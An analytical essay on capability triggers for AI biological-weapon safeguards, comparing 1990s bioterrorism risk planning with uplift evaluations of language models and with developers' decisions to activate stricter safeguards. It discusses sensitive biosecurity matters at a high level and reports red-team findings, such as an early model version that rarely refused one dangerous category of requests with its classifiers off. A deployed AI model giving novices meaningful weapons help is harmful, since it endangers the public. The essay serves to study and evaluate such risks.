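Hansson proposes two tests as a remedy. The test of alternative effects is to look for an opposite effect of the same action that is at least as plausible and important. For example, insect-sized flying robots might serve as weapons, but they might also gather intelligence that makes war less likely. The test of alternative causes is to ask whether the bad outcome is just as plausible without the action. Hansson argues that any useful new technology might widen the gap between those who have it and those who don't, so the fear that nanotechnology will do this is no reason to single out nanotechnology.

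Both tests apply to a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. The model's possible medical benefits are a serious objection to withholding it from everyone, but a weaker objection to blocking only the dangerous answers, because most of those benefits would remain. The second test raises the problem of rival models again, since an attack may be just as plausible without this model.

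These tests alone don't settle much. If two opposite possibilities are equally plausible and equally important, they cancel out. Hansson notes that this only removes the argument against the action and doesn't show that anyone should take it. Betz (2016), in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, calls these symmetry arguments weak and preliminary because more elaborate considerations will make them obsolete.

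Betz calls an outcome possible if it is consistent with current knowledge. Researchers "verify" a possibility by showing that it is consistent, and "falsify" it by showing that it isn't. Many hypotheses have been neither verified nor falsified, and Betz warns against treating those as impossible. In 2001, for example, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change took its range for future sea level entirely from computer models that left out the melting of the polar ice sheets, so it ignored larger rises that nobody had ruled out.

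Betz describes another mistake that matters more for terrorism: assuming that because something could happen, someone is able to bring it about. The number of sun-like stars in our galaxy may be even, for example, but nobody can make it even. Betz has in mind campaigners who call an energy target achievable because some scenario reaches it, although the scenario may depend on luck and on circumstances that no government controls. Similarly, a microbe that kills millions of people is plainly possible, since nature has produced several, but that doesn't show that a particular group could make one and release it effectively.

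### Planning from vulnerability

On March 20, 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing a dozen people and injuring more than a thousand. Congress responded with billions of dollars for counterterrorism. The Department of Health and Human Services alone raised its spending on bioterrorism from $7 million in fiscal year 1996 to about $160 million in 1999.

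*The Threat of Biological Attack*, Siegrist's article in a 1999 special issue of *Emerging Infectious Diseases*, clearly illustrates the reasoning behind such budgets. Siegrist starts from three things an attack requires: a vulnerable target, someone with the capability to attack it, and the intent to do so. He sets capability and intent aside because, he argues, much of what can be done about them is already under way. He concludes that the most work remains, and the return is highest, in making the country less vulnerable. This argument has some merit, especially since he expects the work to reduce the danger from unintentional releases too. But a planner who looks only at vulnerability has no way to tell when to stop spending.

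In *Toxic Terror* (Tucker, 2000), a collection of case studies, Jonathan Tucker, an arms control specialist at the Monterey Institute of International Studies, complains that public discussion dwelt on the vulnerability of large cities and neglected the threat. He argues that a modern city's vulnerability is potentially unlimited, so it can't guide decisions about what to buy or how much. A group poses a real threat only if it has both the capability and the motivation. Tucker and his colleague Amy Sands had already stated their conclusion in the title of a 1999 article, "An Unlikely Threat".

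The case studies also weakened the evidence for the threat. The Congressional Research Service (2003) cites the book in noting that some of the most familiar examples of chemical and biological terrorism had proved exaggerated or poorly supported by evidence. It adds that terrorism experts were still worried, partly because information about these weapons was becoming easier to find.

Officials did talk about likelihood, but loosely. In January 1999 President Bill Clinton said that intelligence reports had persuaded him that a terrorist group was "highly likely" to launch or threaten a germ attack, as Schmid recounts in *Terrorism and the use of weapons of mass destruction*. Clinton's statement combined two very different events, and threats were already common. According to Tucker, the FBI recorded more than 150 anthrax hoaxes in 1998, up from one the year before. Tucker suspects that sensational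 coverage had made these weapons seem glamorous to potential perpetrators. If so, the alarm was helping to cause some of the incidents that seemed to justify it.

Members of Congress asked their audit agency, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), to examine how hard it would be for terrorists without a state's help to kill or injure at least 1,000 people. The health department used that number for planning but acknowledged that it was arbitrary. GAO's *Combating Terrorism* (1999) drew on interviews with scientists, intelligence officials and veterans of the American, British and Soviet weapons programs. These experts described a chain of stages, from obtaining a suitable microbe to releasing it effectively, with a risk of failure, injury or detection along the way. With most biological agents, terrorists would need a relatively high degree of sophistication to cause mass casualties.

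GAO's more important criticism was that agencies were spending billions of dollars without a national assessment of the risk. The intelligence agencies had judged which agents foreign terrorists were more likely to use, but the FBI had no formal written assessment for domestic terrorists. GAO therefore questioned whether the planned national stockpile of drugs and vaccines was the best investment. It wrote that many threats are possible but some are more likely than others. It recommended that the FBI write the missing assessment and sponsor a national one, in which experts from several fields would rank attack scenarios by likelihood of success, so that policy would not rest solely on worst cases. In testimony that October, also titled *Combating Terrorism*, GAO told Congress that policymakers needed the best estimates of specific threats to judge whether they were spending the right amount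 on the right programs.

GAO acknowledged the danger and reported the CIA's view that terrorists' interest in these weapons was real and growing. Tucker wrote after the Tokyo attack that another attack on that scale remained unlikely, but that the potential loss of life justified a significant investment in emergency plans, medical training and medicines. Pilat's reply, *Chemical and Biological Terrorism after Tokyo*, singles this out as one of Tucker's most important points. Stern's reply, *Weapons of Mass Impact*, agreed that terrorists were unlikely to use biological weapons to kill hundreds of thousands of people. Tucker's case for spending is an argument from probability, in which a small chance of a very large loss justifies a sizable budget. If he had learned that the chance was ten times smaller, he would have had a reason to spend less, whereas someone arguing from vulnerability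 alone would not.

In early 2010 the commission behind the 2008 warning, led by the former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent, repeated that a biological attack was highly likely within four years and would transform life in the world's democracies. Critics replied in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Biological Threats* (2010) that the commission exaggerated the threat and that its proposals would not produce the comprehensive approach that public health security needed. The four years passed without such an attack. That is only weak evidence against the forecast, because an event with an 80 percent chance still fails to happen one time in five. But the commission had stated a likelihood and a deadline, so people could check its record afterwards, which they can't do with a warning that an attack could happen.

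### What Aum Shinrikyo could not do

Aum's record suggests that money and education are not enough to carry out a mass-casualty attack. The cult was rich, hired trained chemists from Japanese universities and built its own production plant. Even so, as Tucker points out, its subway attack probably killed fewer people than an ordinary bomb would have. The cult also tried ten times between 1990 and 1995 to carry out a biological attack, and failed every time. *Pathogen Proliferation Threats from the Former Soviet Bioweapons Complex*, citing the arms control scholar Milton Leitenberg, gives one reason: the cult had acquired a harmless vaccine strain of anthrax. Leitenberg later argued at length that American officials had exaggerated the danger of bioterrorism.

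Two other scholars explain such failures by how people learn laboratory work. In *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), Kathleen Vogel argues that American intelligence analysts paid too much attention to materials and published information, and too little to the social and practical conditions in which people get experiments to work. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) compares several state programs with Aum's and finds that well-funded teams of scientists struggled because much of the skill they needed was tacit, learned through practice and from experienced colleagues rather than from written instructions alone. Secrecy and poor management made the problem worse.

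This research fits an older report for Sandia National Laboratories, in which Salerno, Vogel and colleagues compared states with other groups. They found that non-state groups and individuals had generally been more willing than states to use pathogens and toxins, but had concentrated on those that were easier to get. The people most willing to attack were therefore often limited by what they could obtain. An AI model that gave them expert help might ease some of their other limits.

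Aum's ten failures are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because the attempts weren't independent. The same organization made all ten, probably repeating some of its mistakes, so the record is closer to a single trial. Even if the attempts had been independent, each with a one-in-four chance of success, ten failures in a row would still happen about 6 percent of the time. Tucker reports that experts disagreed about whether anyone without a state program could overcome the hardest technical problems. Concluding from Aum that nobody could would mean treating what no one has yet shown to be possible as impossible. But the record does rule out inferring a death toll from a microbe's potential alone. The alarming casualty estimates assumed that attackers could make a potent agent and spread it efficiently, which a rich and determined group had failed to do.

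### The letters of 2001

The people who gave the warnings had a case too. In *The Growing Threat of Biological Weapons*, published in American Scientist at the start of 2001, the biophysicist Steven Block argued that the terrorist threat was very real and about to get worse. That fall somebody mailed anthrax spores to American news organizations and senators, and five people died. Past incidents would have given a planner little reason to expect this. According to Tucker, the only known incident of biological terrorism in the United States until then was in 1984, when a religious cult contaminated salad bars in Oregon, making 751 people ill and killing nobody. Clarke worries about this kind of situation, where the past is a poor guide because the event would be the first of its kind.

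The letters also set off a new round of speculation. Vanity Fair's *Unprepared for the Worst* (2001) reported that experts on bioterrorism were losing sleep over "what-if questions", such as whether Saddam Hussein had given al-Qaeda access to Iraq's biological weapons, whether former Soviet scientists had sold their expertise, and whether someone might do to a whole city what the sender of the letters had done to a few offices. All three were possible at the time. The first became part of the case for invading Iraq, but American investigators later found neither the stockpiles nor a working partnership between Iraq and al-Qaeda.

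The attack itself didn't fit either side's expectations well. It killed far fewer people than the scenarios had, and no terrorist group had taught itself to make a weapon. In an early analysis, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) inferred from reports about the powder's quality that the sender might once have worked in a state's weapons program. The FBI eventually concluded that a scientist at the US Army's own biodefense laboratory had sent the letters, though some scientists dispute the evidence. If the FBI was right, one trained specialist with the right materials killed five people using a method that a wealthy cult had tried without killing anyone. That supports the idea behind the biological triggers, that some people who want to attack lack only the skill and the means. But a trigger based on help to novices would not have been relevant to the letters, because their sender would have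 needed no help.

### The same errors in an if-then commitment

The argument for a capability trigger is similar to the argument from vulnerability. A planner in the 1990s might have reasoned that terrorists could release a deadly microbe in a city, that this would be a catastrophe, and that the country must therefore prepare. A developer reasons that if a model can give novices expert help, some of them could make a biological weapon, that this would be a catastrophe, and that a model with this ability must therefore have safeguards. The developer's conclusion is conditional, so it doesn't call for safeguards until a model has this ability. Once a model does, the developer's argument is much the same as the planner's.

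The error Furedi describes, moving from "could" to "will", is the easiest to avoid, because nobody has to expect an attack to sign an if-then commitment. People can still make this error, for instance by taking a company's decision to activate its safeguards as a sign that it expects an attack.

The clearest improvement is that testing can show the condition hasn't been met. No finding could have shown the planners of the 1990s that New York was invulnerable, and a year without an attack didn't count against their argument, since an attack was still possible. Testers can find that a model gives poor advice, in which case the safeguards aren't required. Much of this advantage disappears under a rule-out standard, which treats missing evidence as a reason to act, as Rumsfeld's remark about the absence of evidence did. But the developer is in a better position than Rumsfeld was, because it has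 the model and can examine it as often as it likes. Whether it can rule out the dangerous capability still depends on how good the tests are.

Once a model meets the condition, it is also likely to stay met, because developers keep making models more capable. Even decades without an attack wouldn't release the company from its promise.

An if-then commitment deals with the drawbacks of acting better than a general warning does, because it names the precautions in advance, so anyone can at least work out what the drawbacks are and who would bear them. Whoever drafts the commitment can apply Hansson's test of alternative effects to each safeguard separately. A filter that blocks a narrow range of answers will occasionally refuse a biologist's legitimate question, which is fairly close to putting down the pistol. Holding back the whole model also gives up whatever good it would have done in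 medicine, which is closer to stopping research on the drug-carrying devices. But the testers won't weigh a safeguard's drawbacks against its benefits if the people who wrote the commitment never did.

GAO wanted estimates of likelihood largely so that the government could rank threats, and the if-then form offers little help with that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one threat has a one-in-100 chance each year of doing $10 billion of damage, and another has a one-in-10,000 chance of doing $100 billion. The expected loss is $100 million a year from the first and $10 million from the second, but ranking by worst case puts the second first. A company ranks threats this way when it attaches stricter safeguards to the more destructive capability. In principle a developer can manage without a better ranking, because it has promised to put every required safeguard in place or delay the model.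 A government does need a better ranking, because it has to divide a budget between AI safeguards, vaccines and the screening of DNA orders, and it can't work out from a list of triggers where to spend the next dollar.

How well a commitment accounts for practical barriers depends first on the wording of its trigger. Anthropic's trigger for known weapons includes deployment, so it covers every stage that GAO described. OpenAI's High threshold, read literally, leaves out release, which Tucker considered the harder part.

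The tests can narrow the trigger further, because written questions measure only the model's knowledge. A developer that relies on them has to assume that a novice could turn this knowledge into successful laboratory work. Vogel criticizes intelligence analysts for much the same assumption. But a model can also answer follow-up questions and suggest why an experiment failed, which is part of what an experienced colleague does. Aum's failures therefore don't show how well a novice with a good model would do, and researchers can find out only by putting novices in a laboratory.

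Intent is left out now much as it was in the 1990s. Siegrist named it and then put it aside, and most capability triggers don't mention it. AI companies have a better excuse than the planners did, because they have no spies or police files. GAO could point to government agencies whose job was to study terrorists, and some of those agencies had already produced estimates for foreign groups.

Governments do have them, and the records of the 1990s suggest where to look. A model that coaches novices adds danger mainly by helping people who want to attack but lack the skill, some of whom leave traces when they make threats or try to acquire materials. Tucker reports that in 1998 the FBI opened 146 investigations into threats or attempts involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. He puts hoaxes at about 80 percent of alleged chemical and biological cases. If the same share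 held for all 146 investigations, about 30 of them concerned something other than a hoax. Few of those would have been plans for mass murder. Tucker also cites a 1994 survey of 244 incidents of chemical and biological terrorism since World War I, in which only a quarter had a political motive, and criminals, disgruntled employees and others were responsible for the rest. A count of such cases is not an attempt rate for catastrophic attacks, but the people who write triggers could start from it.

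## Can tests show that a model would help someone make a biological weapon?

A commitment that depends on what a model can do is useful only if the developer can find out what the model can do. Nobody can run the decisive experiment, which would have people try to make and release a real weapon, so testers use substitutes. The cheapest tests barely resemble a real attempt, while the slowest and most expensive closely resemble parts of one.

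| Kind of test | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Question sets | What the model knows | Whether a person could get that knowledge out of the model and use it |
| Computer tasks with human participants | How much better people solve problems on a screen with the model | All physical work |
| Planning exercises | How good a written plan people can produce with the model | Whether they could carry out the plan |
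| Laboratory trials with harmless stand-ins | How many people complete some of the physical steps | Getting materials, avoiding detection, releasing a weapon |
| The full experiment | The chance that an attempt succeeds | Nothing, but nobody can run it |

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends reading these tests like any other scientific experiment, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims the measurements support. Most of the measurements come from the first few rows of the table, but a capability trigger is a claim about the last row.

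### What a pass and a fail are worth

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its new model has reached the trigger. It can give the model an easy test, such as a set of exam questions, or a hard one, such as guiding an amateur through demanding laboratory work. The pass rates below are invented, and the last two columns follow from them by Bayes' theorem.

| | A dangerous model passes | A harmless model passes | Chance the model is dangerous, after a fail | Chance the model is dangerous, after a pass |
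|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy test | 99 percent | 70 percent | 1 percent | 38 percent |
| Hard test | 80 percent | 10 percent | 9 percent | 77 percent |

Almost any dangerous model would pass the easy test, so failing it is strong evidence that a model isn't dangerous, provided the testers got the model to perform at its best. Passing is much weaker evidence of danger, because most harmless models pass too. As models improve, even harmless ones pass nearly every time, and the test stops being informative.

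Karnofsky's "limit evals", the hardest practical tests, are meant for that stage. In the example, a pass on the hard test raises the estimate from 30 to 77 percent, which is strong evidence but not proof. A fail on the hard test is less reassuring than a fail on the easy one, because a dangerous model can fail a hard test through bad luck or clumsy users. It therefore makes sense to start with easy tests and move to harder ones as models pass them. By 2025, models had passed many of the easier biology tests.

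### Biology on a screen

The best-known question set is the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virology laboratories. Each question comes with a list of statements, and an answer counts as correct only if it picks out all the true ones and no others. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that specialists had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except AI models and their colleagues. They got about 22 percent right. The score is low partly because an expert who judges four statements correctly and misses a fifth gets no credit.

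In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 57 percent, according to *Section 2*, a set of published notes on Anthropic's report about the model. These scores show that a model knows a great deal about what goes wrong in a virology laboratory, but not that a novice would know what to ask it or could do the work after getting a good answer. Such scores make it hard to rule out that a model has reached a biological trigger, but they don't show on their own that it has.

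Zhang and colleagues took the next step by giving the questions to people, who worked either with AI models or with only the internet. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between the two conditions. Another 47, with technical backgrounds and some programming experience, worked on longer computing problems, usually one each, under one of the two conditions. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

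Novices' accuracy rose from about 5 percent without models to just over 17 percent with them, a large gain of roughly three and a half times. The headline claim that they were 4.16 times as accurate treats an odds ratio (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) as a ratio of accuracies. Novices with models did better on seven of the eight sets of tasks. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5 percent with the internet and 28 percent with models, which was higher than the experts' score.

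The exception was a long virology design task for which the researchers gave participants the key scientific paper. The group without models did about as well as the group with them (58 percent against 53). Zhang and colleagues favor the explanation that much of a model's value on such a task comes from finding the right source. They also report that they accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task and that the models sometimes refused to help, so the comparison is imperfect.

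The novices often did worse with the models than the models did alone. On a molecular biology test, people with models scored 25 percent, while the best model alone scored 49 percent. Most participants tried to verify the models' answers, but Zhang and colleagues found that those who deferred more tended to do better. A novice who had copied the best model's answers would have gained more than the 4.16 figure, at least on a written test.

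Other tests evaluate models working on their own. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents, which are models that can use software tools and work through several steps, on tasks that combine biology with programming. The leading agents matched or exceeded human experts. In one demonstration, an OpenAI model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot used to assemble pieces of DNA. This is a small sign that a machine could take over some of the manual work that novices find difficult, but only for someone who has the robot.

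### Plans on paper

Early planning exercises found little evidence that models helped. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes an OpenAI study of 100 people in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, gave at most a mild improvement over the internet alone, too small to be statistically significant. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, had teams plan attacks with and without a model and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. These results were reassuring about the models of the time, but they have little bearing on models released three years later.

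Anthropic ran two exercises of this kind for the Claude Mythos Preview system card, the company's report on the model's abilities and risks. In one, biologists used the model to write a virology laboratory protocol, and in the other they used it to plan a whole catastrophic scenario. According to *Section 2*, none of the protocols written with Mythos Preview was complete, and they averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. In the second exercise, graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed.

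The average number of failures fell from 6.6 with Opus 4.6 to 4.3, but the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, so progress wasn't steady. Because Opus 4.6 did worse than its predecessor by a full failure, some of the difference between models is probably noise. These averages also compare one model with another, so they don't measure uplift over the internet.

It isn't clear how dangerous a protocol with 4.3 critical failures is. Someone who followed it once would probably fail, but a persistent person would see that something had gone wrong, describe it to the model and try again, which a written exercise doesn't allow. Even a flawless protocol could fail if the person using it lacked the ability to carry it out. The exercise shows that Mythos Preview didn't give biologists a finished recipe, which counts against the strongest reading of the triggers, but a model could still give meaningful help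 without one.

### Novices in a laboratory

The largest attempt to test the physical work was a randomized trial that the research group Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial. Earlier laboratory studies were short or had ten or fewer participants. Active Site recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Seventy-seven could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 could use only the internet.

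Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Staff taught participants safety but no techniques. Participants had to find methods themselves and pick the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The people assessing the samples didn't know which group each came from.

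Four people in the model group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed all three core tasks. In a second analysis combining all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model would multiply a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. They estimated a 95 percent chance that the true figure was between 0.74 and 2.62.

These results are compatible, although the first suggests that models slightly hindered people and the second that they helped. The first rests on nine successes, and the model group would have been ahead if two more of its members had finished. The combined analysis also uses the results of the many participants who completed one or two tasks, and it adjusts for the tasks' difficulty and the participants' skill. Its estimate is above 1 because the model group did better on four of the five tasks. When Hong and colleagues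 used the same method to estimate completion of the core tasks alone, they got a ratio of 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35), compared with a raw ratio of 0.79 (interval 0.24 to 2.62). All three intervals overlap, and each ranges from some hindrance to more than a doubling.

The models most likely gave modest help. The probability that they gave at least some help on a typical task is about 86 percent. They may well have given none, and a fivefold gain on a typical task is very unlikely. The combined analysis deserves less weight than the first comparison because the researchers chose it after seeing how few people finished.

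The trial was too small given how few participants succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them, and forecasters had also expected many more people to finish. If models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial with so few successes would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting it.

The model group did a little better on other measures. In that group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent in the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The researchers also broke the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the model group completed the step. These advantages made almost no difference to the final result after eight weeks. They might help someone with a year to succeed, though the trial can't show that.

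### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

The obvious explanation for the low completion rates is that laboratory work depends on skills people learn by practice, which is how Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley explain failures in weapons programs. Some of the trial's evidence fits this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos show people what to do with their hands. People with models also became somewhat less confident in them between the second week and the eighth, while people without models became more convinced that a model would have helped.

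In November 2026, researchers at RAND and SecureBio published a different explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). SecureBio is a biosecurity nonprofit whose staff also worked on the study by Zhang and colleagues. The researchers reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models, concentrating on DNA assembly, the one task that the internet group had finished more often. Before any hands-on work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied collection, which they could do entirely on a computer.

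The reanalysis found that only 33 of the 60 people in the model group who asked for materials chose correctly. The original analysis had counted 56, which suggested that this choice was rarely the problem, but many had asked for several pieces, only some of them correct, and later used the wrong ones. Of the 33, 29 also used a suitable method, and 12 of those 29 (41 percent) succeeded. The models had often given wrong advice.

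If all 60 had started from a workable design and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who got the design right may also have been more careful at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that nobody can know how the others would have done, but the models seem to have caused a good part of the failure. This matters for a trigger because a developer can remove bad advice by releasing a better model, while people's manual skills improve no faster than before. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

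Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that people have lumped together skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without it, but needs years to learn to diagnose a failure that no manual describes. They think the simplest kinds of misuse need only the basic skills, and that inexperience is therefore a weak defense.

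The trial partly supports this argument. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher or a model, which surprised the researchers. But 17 of the 29 people in the model group with a workable DNA design still failed, even though they had a stocked laboratory, a defined goal and no need to work in secret. A person could learn adequate technique within weeks and still be far from able to make a weapon.

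### Safeguards, experts and old models

The uplift a trial finds also depends on whether the model's safeguards are on. Active Site switched off the safety classifiers, so its result comes closer to measuring what the models can do than what an ordinary customer can get from them. Zhang and colleagues left the safeguards on. They report that 90 percent of participants with models showed no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards, and conclude that the safeguards of the time hardly reduced misuse. That conclusion is too strong, because their questions came from academic test sets, and a filter designed to stop someone assembling a weapon might reasonably let many of them through. The absence of complaints is also weak evidence of how often the safeguards intervened.

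A developer needs to test the unprotected model for the "if" part of its commitment and the protected product for the "then" part. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers both. OpenAI gave SecureBio several versions of its newest flagship model, including one without biological safeguards. On biology questions, the model was highly capable but showed no distinct jump over earlier ones. SecureBio also found that an early version, with its classifiers off, rarely refused requests in one dangerous category. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused them all. If SecureBio had tested only the finished product, it would probably have missed this weakness, because the product's classifiers blocked these requests throughout.

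The lack of a distinct jump could mean that the model has improved little at biology, or that the questions no longer detect the improvements that matter. Developers have started to add tests closer to laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces 100 tasks in which an agent interprets the raw data of routine experiments, including failed ones and ambiguous images. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes another test, which measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out alone with harmless organisms. These tests are still run on a computer, but they cover some of what an experienced colleague contributes when an experiment goes wrong.

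Laboratory trials are too slow to keep up with model releases. Active Site's trial took eight weeks to run and about six more months to be published. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model while participants were still working in the lab, and the trial's main models were several generations old by late 2026. Karnofsky's limit evals share this problem, since even the hardest practical test, if it takes most of a year, can produce results only for a model that its developer has already replaced. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still wrote that future studies could find larger uplift from newer models.

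There is also little laboratory evidence about people who already have training, although they may gain the most. A trained biologist could often tell a wrong answer from a right one, which the novices in Active Site's trial often couldn't do, and might use a model to work in a neighboring field, a possibility that *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* raises. In an example from legitimate research, OpenAI reports that it worked with the company Red Queen Bio to have GPT-5 suggest changes to a routine laboratory method over several rounds of experiments, and the method became 79 times as efficient. This shows that a model can give professionals useful help with laboratory work, which a trial that recruits only novices would miss. The project didn't compare experts who had a model with experts who didn't, so the figure doesn't measure uplift.

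### What the results imply for the triggers

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create a known threat. Active Site's trial fits this definition well. Four-fifths of the participants were undergraduates and half were in biological fields, and the comparison group had the internet without AI models, much as people did in 2021. The best estimate for the models of mid-2025 is a gain of about 40 percent on a typical task. OpenAI doesn't say how large a gain counts as "meaningful". If 40 percent is enough, those models had probably reached the threshold for laboratory skills, but they almost certainly hadn't if it takes a fivefold gain.

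Karnofsky's trigger is a chance of success above 10 percent. In the trial, 5.2 percent of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks, and with a group that small the true rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 13 percent. Karnofsky's imagined attacker has six months instead of the participants' eight weeks, which would raise the rate. The attacker would also have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, join the steps together and release the result, which would lower it, perhaps by a great deal. On balance, the mid-2025 models were probably below his trigger. Five novices who had the internet but no model also completed the core tasks, so a success rate alone doesn't measure what AI adds.

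The answer is less clear for the models of late 2026. They score higher on the question sets than the experts who took them, and they no longer give some of the bad advice that held novices back in 2025. Both changes suggest more uplift, but no laboratory result shows how much. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. That may well be right, but Active Site's results alone don't support so strong a conclusion.

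The triggers for novel weapons are harder to test. They concern well-funded teams of trained people, so trials with novices are almost irrelevant. Anthropic's wording also compares the model with a world that has only the AI of 2023, so a comparison group restricted to the internet is a different baseline. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare experts such a project would need, and reached the same view of Claude Opus 5.5 later that month. Checking such a judgment requires people who can tell whether a model's work is as good as a leading specialist's. Only a few hundred people have that expertise, and Zhang and colleagues think that even experts are losing the ability to evaluate models reliably.

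## What did developers do when the tests could not settle the matter?

In May 2025 Anthropic was ready to release Claude Opus 4 but couldn't tell whether the model had reached the company's trigger for known chemical and biological weapons, so it released the model with the stricter ASL-3 safeguards. OpenAI made a similar choice that summer, and both companies have since repeated it with stronger models. In most of these cases, the company had neither concluded nor ruled out that its model could help a novice make a weapon.

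### The decision on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic distinguishes rule-out tests, where a poor score means a model is below the trigger, from rule-in tests, where a good score means it has probably reached the trigger. In the system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic explains that most of its tests are rule-out tests, and that rule-in tests are much harder to run because they usually need human participants. A model that does well on the rule-out tests can therefore leave the company with few ways to find out how dangerous it is.

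The results for Opus 4 were mixed. The scores on the two virology tasks allow the model five attempts.

| Test | Anthropic's line | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial with people | Uplift of 2.8 times or less is acceptable; 5 times or more is a significant added risk | 2.53 times |
| Virology task 1 | Below 50 percent rules the trigger out; above 80 percent rules it in | 83 percent |
| Virology task 2 | Same | 72 percent |
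| Virology Capabilities Test | The experts' average, 22.1 percent | Above the line, as was the previous model |
| Questions on biological weapons | Matching or beating experts on more than 80 percent | Beat experts on 17 of 33 |

In the planning trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only the internet averaged 25 percent on the graders' scale, and people who also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, averaged 63 percent. The ratio of 2.53 was below Anthropic's limit for acceptable risk, but Anthropic judged it too close to the limit to rule out that the model had reached the trigger.

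That was reasonable for such a small trial. Anthropic reports each average as plus or minus 13 points, so the true ratio could easily have been above 2.8. The trial could clear a model or leave the question open, but it couldn't show that a model was over the upper line of 5. The internet group averaged 25 percent, so even perfect plans from the other group would have produced a ratio of only 4. On the other hand, every participant made critical errors, and Anthropic considers a written plan a much weaker test than real work.

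Anthropic also used judgment in deciding what counted as ruling out a trigger. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released alongside Opus 4, scored 55 and 64 percent on the virology tasks, both in the middle zone. Its uplift in the planning trial was 1.70-fold. Anthropic decided that Sonnet 4 was below the trigger and released it with only the baseline safeguards.

Anthropic had chosen the safeguards for its next top model before it had the final test results. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, the company decided to protect that next model at the higher level even if it hadn't established the need. It wanted the safeguards ready before they became necessary, and it wanted practice in running them. Under an if-then commitment, the test results would have triggered the safeguards, but Anthropic already planned to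 use them, and the tests of Opus 4 gave it no reason to leave them off.

Anthropic's public announcement, *Activating ASL3 Protections*, presents the decision as proactive and notes that the policy allows the company to err on the side of caution. But it also explains that the policy *requires* the higher safeguards if the company hasn't yet determined that a model is far enough below the trigger, so Anthropic had little choice once it found that it couldn't rule the trigger out.

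The safeguards included classifiers, at first aimed only at biological weapons, and more than 100 security controls. One control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights. The weights are a very large file, so a thief would need a long time to copy them, which gives the company a chance to notice. Anthropic called the safeguards provisional and reserved the right to remove them if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the trigger.

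### Later ratings

In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that could operate a computer, as High in biology. It did the same with GPT-5 in August. Both times it acted as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

The reasoning had barely changed a year later. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, rated all three models in the family High in biology, including the two smaller and cheaper ones. OpenAI had never before rated the smaller models in a family High in any category. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gave the company's new flagship the same biology rating, based on four tests of laboratory knowledge.

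| Test of GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's line | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31 percent | 56 percent | 63 percent |
| Errors in published lab procedures | 54 percent | 41 percent | 45 percent |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80 percent | 63 percent | 90 percent |
| Errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36 percent | 48 percent | 63 percent |

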